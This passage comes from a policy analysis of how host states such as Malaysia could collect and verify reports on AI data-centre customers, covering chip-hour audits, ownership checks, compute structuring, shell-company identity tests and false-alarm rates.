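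A reporting law would help a host answer that accusation, since the host could point to the names it had collected and the companies it had questioned. But if Malaysia's own files listed a Chinese-owned customer with 50,000,000 TPP and no US licence, the government could no longer say that it hadn't known, so some officials may prefer not to have that information.

### Bargaining power after November 2026

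Malaysia depends heavily on this industry. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, ahead of China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. The operators whose customers Malaysia would ask about therefore come largely from countries it has strong reason not to antagonize.

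Before it builds, a foreign operator can choose another country, so the host state has to be accommodating. Once the operator has spent money on a site it can't move, the host has more leverage. Economists call this shift the obsolescing bargain. Malaysia is in both positions, with 55 data centres in operation and 62 more approved. A harsh rule for existing sites might deter the sponsors of the new ones, while a rule for new sites alone would not cover the machines already running.

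The Speedmatrix episode is better evidence of Washington's power than of Malaysia's. Speedmatrix's landlord, DayOne, began to drop the company on the same day that Malaysia advised operators to shut out the blacklisted companies. But DayOne also had a possible US stock market listing to protect, so it might have done so without Malaysia's advice.

Malaysia may be able to use some of that power. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects which rely on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to get funding. An operator in that position has to show its lenders who its customers are. A government report confirming the names might help, and an operator with nothing to hide could find it easier to borrow in a country where the government checks who the customers are.

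This argument works best on neoclouds and local firms, which need US licences for new chips, and less well on American hyperscalers, which are exempt. If the exemption increases the hyperscalers' market share, the companies that least need the host state's help will run more of the country's computing. They would also be the most likely to ask the US government to intervene against a reporting law, although it would find it awkward to object to a host collecting the same facts that it demands itself.

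Smaller hosts have less to bargain with. A country with a single cloud region, or one hoping for its first, could lose it by requiring more reporting than its neighbours do. It may have to wait until a larger host or a group of hosts has made such reports normal.

### Whether information gathered for Washington reaches the host

A host state might hardly need its own reporting law if the United States shared the information it collects. Operators send their licence applications to Washington, and exporters who use the exemption for American companies also have to file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Washington could therefore have monthly data on chips going to American operators in Johor before Malaysia has finished designing its own reporting form.

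US law keeps export licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The US government might share some of them with a partner government, but a host state would be relying on US goodwill.

The recent record is not encouraging. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained, Garekar reports, that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. It cited in particular the case of Super Micro, an American server maker involved in Singapore's inquiry into possible false declarations. Meanwhile, Indonesian police had searched Megaspeed's local company at the FBI's request. In Malaysia, Johari said "We cannot simply accuse," according to AsiaOne. He said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted the shipping manifests before acting.

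Investigators in criminal and customs cases like these often keep evidence to themselves, so the United States might share more about ordinary licences than these cases indicate. Still, nothing in the November responses suggests that any host has been promised a copy.

A host state could require any company that applies for a US licence for computing in its territory to file the customer section of the application with the host on the same day. Complying would take little work, and the rule would be quick to write. The timing is favourable because operators with existing Chinese-owned customers will be preparing their applications before the February deadline. The requirement would cover only the customers that the US rule covers, so the robot maker in the sample report would not appear in the filings.

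Allison and Triolo suggested a broader arrangement in 2024, in which AI developers report to their own national governments and those governments share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. This would address many of the complaints about sending foreign companies' secrets to Washington, but it was designed for countries that have AI developers. Under such a scheme, Velmora would report its training run to Switzerland. Malaysia, which hosts the chips, would learn Velmora's name only if the Swiss government agreed to share it or if Malaysia also required Kestrel to provide the name when confirming the report.

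## How reports can be checked, and how often identity checks fail

Kestrel's report on Velmora could be wrong because Kestrel left out 2,000 of Velmora's chips, described training as inference, or unknowingly accepted a forged share register. A host state already has some means of catching such errors: it can check customs records and the electricity meter, and it can inspect the building. It has much less independent evidence about who owns a foreign customer, and similar duties to identify owners have worked poorly in banking and company formation.

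### Accounting for every chip-hour

An auditor who checks only the customers listed in a report will never find one that the operator left out, so it is better to start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier tests the register, and the data centre shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to break the rule. They were writing about treaties between states but note that many of the same methods would work on companies.

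A site with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. Each should appear in the records as billed use, the operator's own use, repair or idle time. An efficient run of 10^25 FLOP needs 4.7 million H100-hours, so an auditor has to account for nearly 96% of the hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. An operator that recorded 10% of the hours as idle or repair time would leave room for two such runs.

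The auditor can check the register by comparing the control plane's logs with invoices and bank statements. Payments are especially useful because they may come from someone other than the named customer. If Apex paid the deposits listed in Megaspeed's records, the payments would have appeared in a Megaspeed company's bank statements, whatever name was on the cloud account.

An operator that keeps its own logs can change them later. To guard against this, a host could require a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changes the file, the code no longer matches it. The code reveals nothing about customers, but it can't detect entries that were false from the start.

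Scher and Thiergart also suggest re-running parts of a declared workload on computers that both sides trust, though they call such computers "a tall order". Re-running would test the customer's description directly, but the verifier would need the customer's code and data. This check would be excessive for a routine report about warehouse robots.

### Import records and the power meter

Every chip that an operator has imported and not re-exported or scrapped should be in its racks or its storeroom. Inspectors could start checking this now, without new technology, and they would only need to check a random sample. If 5% of the chips on the operator's list are missing, a random sample of 59 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

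A sample from the list can't reveal a chip that was never on it, so the inspector also has to choose racks in the hall and look up their serial numbers, and compare the whole list with customs records and the chipmaker's sales.

The electricity meter gives a rough check on how busy the chips were. In the 100-megawatt example, an operator that reported 20,000 of its 50,000 accelerators idle for a month would have trouble explaining a reading of 100 megawatts. A hidden tenant with 2,500 accelerators would be harder to spot, because it would use only 5 megawatts, and a change in the weather might alter the cooling load by that much.

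### Ownership registers

How much can be learned by checking a customer's declared owners against a government register depends on how the names got into the register. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, noted that Britain's public register of company owners required no proof at the time. Its entries included a "Mr XXXXXX" and an owner whose country of residence was "Heaven". If a company invents an owner for such a register and gives the same name to its cloud operator, the two records will match.

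A host should prefer documents that somebody had a reason to check, such as a bank's loan file or audited accounts. It could also ask the tax office in the parent company's country. These checks take time, so they are practical for fifteen large customers at a site but not for several hundred small ones.

### Insiders and penalties

An operator's staff may know things that no document shows. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking a wide range of claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret training network with tens of thousands of sites and argues that nobody could guarantee the silence of every technician who visited them. Hiding a tenant in one building might require the silence of only a few people in sales, billing and network operations.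 But those people would have better evidence than a visiting technician, and a host could offer them a reward and protection from dismissal.

MIRI also proposes challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that is under suspicion. A host state can carry these out on its own territory without a treaty if its law allows unannounced visits.

Penalties have to reflect the chance of being caught. At US$2 per chip-hour, a customer with 16,384 H100s pays about US$14 million for 18 days. If the host catches one false report in ten, the fine has to exceed US$140 million for the operator to expect to lose money by hiding that customer. This assumes the operator could not have rented the chips to anyone else, so a smaller fine might be enough when demand is high. The penalty should be much lower if the customer deceived the operator than if the operator knew the truth. Otherwise, operators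 might refuse every customer with a complicated ownership structure.

### Splitting a run among operators

Accurate reports can still fail to reveal a large training run if a customer splits the workload among accounts or operators to keep each part below a reporting threshold. This is called compute structuring. The term comes from finance, where criminals split large cash deposits for the same reason.

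Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25. The developer could train for a month with one operator, save the partly trained model, and continue with a second and then a third, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the easiest method because the technical work hardly changes. The developer could also use all three operators at once, with the three groups of chips exchanging updates, or disguise the job, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like running a chatbot.

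Heim and colleagues consider it fairly simple for one operator to detect a training run split among its own data centres, but much harder to detect one split among several companies. They add that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times more training compute. A developer trying to stay below a fixed threshold would therefore need more and more operators, and each additional contract would increase the chance that someone notices.

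Seferis and Fist propose pooling the operators' records, either with a regulator or among the operators themselves. The method works as follows.

1. Each operator classifies its customers' workloads. A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if its total operations, its speed and the traffic between its servers all exceed set limits. If it exceeds only one or two of the limits, it counts as "potentially training".
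2. Whoever holds the pooled records collects all of one customer's possible training jobs.
3. They add up the jobs that ran one after another.
4. They separately add up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then check combinations of both kinds.
5. They select the customer for inspection if a total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within about three years.

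The limits in step 1 must be low enough to catch the parts of a divided run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest counting any job above 10^24. They chose three years or more for the speed test because a developer who took that long would fall behind other developers.

The speed test works better for very large runs than for runs near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 107 H100s at peak speed could perform that much computation in three years, so a host that used the EU's threshold would select almost every serious AI customer for inspection. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 1,070 H100s.

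The method also assumes that fewer than ten operators can host a frontier run. That may be true for the largest models, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 2,500 H100s for four months, which many neoclouds could supply. The precise number of operators makes a practical difference because one operator that refuses to share its records leaves a gap, though Seferis and Fist say the number doesn't matter.

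### Pooling across names and borders

The pooled search begins with one customer's identity, so it can miss a developer that rents through subsidiaries nobody has linked to their parent company. Seferis and Fist suggest protecting privacy by sharing codes instead of names, which would work only if each corporate group had a single code. Egan and Heim expect ownership disclosure to reduce this problem, but they also expect some buyers to keep hiding their identity, so they suggest that a government team do its own investigations and spot checks.

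When runs cross borders, governments have to pool their records too, and Seferis and Fist consider coordination between countries the main difficulty. Three neighbours that already host many of the same operators could start without a worldwide system by pooling reports on customers whose usage exceeds a low threshold. This would at least make it harder to split a run within the region.

Training methods are also changing in ways that help a developer hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a run called INTELLECT-1 in which computers connected over the internet exchanged updates every 38 minutes instead of after every step. If sites training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B exchanged 16-bit updates that rarely, each would send about 810 gigabytes at a time, an average of less than 3 gigabits per second. A large cloud customer might use that much bandwidth for ordinary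 purposes.

Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic for a frontier model, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. They note that some early experiments used only four servers with eight GPUs each. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that a developer could lengthen the intervals to blur the pattern. It concludes that the new methods make this kind of splitting much more feasible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to try it.

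Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts hardly had to communicate. Some models consist of many "experts" that each handle part of the work. If developers could train the experts separately and combine them at the end, the pooled records would contain several unconnected jobs.

### One operator's mistake

Pooling works only if each operator recognises its part of the run as training. In the example of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run, if one operator labels its third as ordinary inference, the pooled total falls to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. If each operator recognises disguised training nine times out of ten and their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari write that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training from their hosts.

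Seferis and Fist rely on the fact that a disguise can only add activity. Fake traffic may make a training job look like a chatbot, but it can't reduce the operations, speed or internal traffic that the training needs, so the job will still exceed the limits. This argument is good as long as "potentially training" remains a very broad category. That category will also include large chatbots and weather simulations, whose operators then have to answer an inspector's questions. A regulator could spare them by using a more selective classifier, but a clever disguise would then be more likely to work.

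### What happens when a stranger asks for an anonymous company

Pooling also depends on operators knowing who their customers are. US cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify customers in June 2026, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted. The US rule from November is only weeks old, so evidence on how well such checks work has to come from other industries.

The best evidence on how often identity checks fail comes from an experiment called Global Shell Games. In 2010 and 2011, researchers posing as consultants sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,800 firms that set up companies for clients. The researchers asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. International standards require these firms to establish who really owns each company they create. The researchers varied the customer's nationality and story at random, so that some customers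 looked much riskier than others. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails and a larger pool of firms.

| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without any identification | 8.7% | 10% |

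Of the firms that replied, 22% in the first round and about a quarter in the second asked for no identification. On average, a customer would have had to approach eleven firms in the first round and ten in the second to get an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues caution that the pool of firms had changed, so the slight decline may mean little. But identity checks had not visibly improved after a decade of new ownership laws.

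Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. A customer needed about 10 approaches to firms in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to be offered a company without identification, compared with more than 25 in tax havens. Only 22% of the emails to American firms got a reply, but over 40% of those replies made that offer. A cloud operator might therefore be wrong to check a customer from Delaware less strictly than one from the Cayman Islands.

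Reminding firms of the rule didn't help. In the first round outside the United States, 9.0% of firms offered an anonymous company when the email mentioned the international standard, compared with 8.7% when it didn't, according to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Customers with apparent links to terrorism got fewer such offers (5.4%), but firms were also less likely to ask them for proper documents, and many firms didn't answer them at all.

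For a host state, these findings bear most directly on the companies that sign cloud contracts. Anyone who wants to rent chips anonymously can probably get a company to do it through, often for less than a few thousand dollars. An operator that collects the company's certificate of incorporation will have a genuine document but still won't know who is behind the company.

The failure rate itself applies less well to operators' own checks. A firm that sells companies by email has little reason to study each buyer, whereas an operator may spend weeks negotiating a large chip contract. A cloud customer also has fewer sellers to try. If each seller has a 10% chance of failing to check, a customer who can approach thousands of sellers will almost certainly find one that fails, but a customer who needs a cluster that only three operators can supply has a 27% chance.

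### Banks and larger customers

The same research group tested whether banks take more care. It set up 12 companies in places with different reputations and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries about corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies when deciding whether to offer an account or what to ask about ownership.

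The size of the customer made no clear difference either. Banks responded similarly to companies claiming annual revenues of US$500,000, US$3 million and US$30 million, which gives less reason to expect that operators will automatically be careful with large customers. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the real owner, so papers for any representative might have been enough.

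Before signing a large chip contract, an operator will want to know whether the customer can pay, because the contract may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the operator may have to buy hardware specially for it. But a credit check doesn't necessarily show who will use the chips, and a front company with a generous backer could pass one more easily than an honest start-up.

These experiments measured what firms asked for, but a bank that asks the right questions may still accept false answers or stop very little crime. Findley, Gullo and colleagues say that effectiveness is inherently difficult to measure when the crime depends on secrecy. They quote David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the international standards, who said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" and had often become box-ticking. His figure was a judgement on how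 banks apply the rules. It doesn't mean that every criminal gets through, and a host state can't apply it to cloud customers.

### Stolen and borrowed cloud accounts

Funnull ran a content delivery network, a service that passes web traffic through many servers, and its customers included scam and gambling sites. According to Hackread's *FUNNULL Unmasked*, it rented over 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon's cloud and nearly 200 from Microsoft's. Silent Push, the security firm that investigated, concluded in *Infrastructure Laundering* that Funnull was probably using fraudulent or stolen accounts. Amazon and Microsoft kept banning the addresses, but new ones appeared every few weeks. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Silent Push still found dozens of the same addresses in use in January 2025.

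Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026) describes how, after US sanctions in 2025, a scam network that had relied on Funnull turned to "account mules", who steal or acquire accounts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare.

Stealing an account is a poor way to get thousands of GPUs, because the owner would notice the bill and the operator would probably want to discuss such a large order. Paying a real company to use its account is a more serious threat to a reporting rule, because the company's papers would be genuine. Fifty companies that each rented 64 chips would together control 3,200, enough to exceed a trigger of 50,000,000 TPP. Training one model across fifty separate accounts would be difficult, but a sanctioned firm that only wanted to run finished models could easily use them.

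### Swedish data centres and the tax office

Sweden's tax agency has had to establish who used the machines in a data centre and for what, much as a host state would have to. A business can normally reclaim the value-added tax (VAT) on its equipment if it sells taxable services, such as computing power. Mining cryptocurrency for oneself generally falls outside the tax because there is no identifiable customer, so a miner can't reclaim the VAT on its servers. Miners therefore have a reason to describe themselves as cloud companies.

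In audits covering 2020 to 2023, the agency raised the tax of 18 companies by a total of about one billion kronor. For 2024 to 2026, it raised the tax of nine companies by a total of 529 million kronor, of which 471 million was VAT and 57 million was penalties, according to Karlgren (2026), in *Halv miljard in i razzia mot kryptoföretag* ("Half a billion collected in crackdown on crypto companies"). Patrik Lillqvist, the agency's head of intelligence, said that the companies often had special arrangements to conceal mining, and that the investigations were complex partly because it was hard to establish who was actually using the equipment.

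HIVE and Northern Data dispute this, saying they sold computing services to identifiable customers, according to TheEnergyMag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI*. HIVE has lost in two courts and applied in July 2026 to appeal to a third, more than three years after the first decision against it. Northern Data's cases had not reached a final assessment.

The totals show that an operator may misdescribe its workloads when it can profit from doing so, and that a determined authority with access to its financial records can build a case against it. AI operators could have a similar motive to invent customers if a rule treated their own training more strictly than the computing they rent out. The totals don't show how common false descriptions are, because the agency presumably chose companies it already suspected.

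A training rule would be harder to enforce for two reasons. Some mining machines can do little else, so an inspector can learn something by looking at them, but the same GPU can be used to train a model or to run one for customers. Violations would also have to be caught sooner. A tax office can recover unpaid tax years later, but by then a developer would have finished its model.

### Nine hidden runs and two hundred false alarms

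Like the workload classifiers described earlier, even a good check on reports produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a group of host states receives reports on 20,000 accounts, and the operators of ten accounts each conceal a training run they should have reported. A check that catches 90% of the concealed runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would find nine of the runs. It would also flag about 200 innocent accounts, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

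The alarms are still useful, because an investigator who picked 209 accounts at random would probably find no concealed run. If each flagged account takes two days to investigate, two people could finish the list in about a year. They could finish sooner by first requesting payment records and allocation logs. If this second check kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about eight real cases and ten false ones would remain for a full inspection. But the two checks have to rely on different evidence, since a forged ownership document could mislead both if both relied on it.

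Raising the reporting threshold removes many small accounts, most of them innocent. The table assumes that a few concealed runs also fall below the new threshold because their developers have split them up. In the last row, all the accounts remain, but the check requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so it catches 70% of concealed runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Accounts reported | Concealed runs among them | Runs found | Runs missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
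| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original threshold | 20,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| Higher threshold | 1,000 | 9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Very high threshold | 200 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 74% |
| Original threshold, stronger evidence | 20,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26% |

The threshold in the second row looks like the best choice. It misses about one more run than the original and avoids about 190 pointless investigations. The very high threshold makes nearly every alarm worth pursuing, but it misses almost half of the runs. These results depend on how many developers respond to a higher threshold by splitting their work. If all ten did, the shorter list would contain none of the runs, so a host that raises its threshold also needs pooled records of smaller accounts.

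In practice, a regulator wouldn't know that its check caught 90% of concealed runs, because it would never hear about the ones it missed. It could learn more by using the method of Global Shell Games and sending operators test customers, such as a newly formed company with a hidden owner that asks to rent 1,000 chips. If it sent 30 and operators stopped them all, the regulator could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten similar customers would get through.
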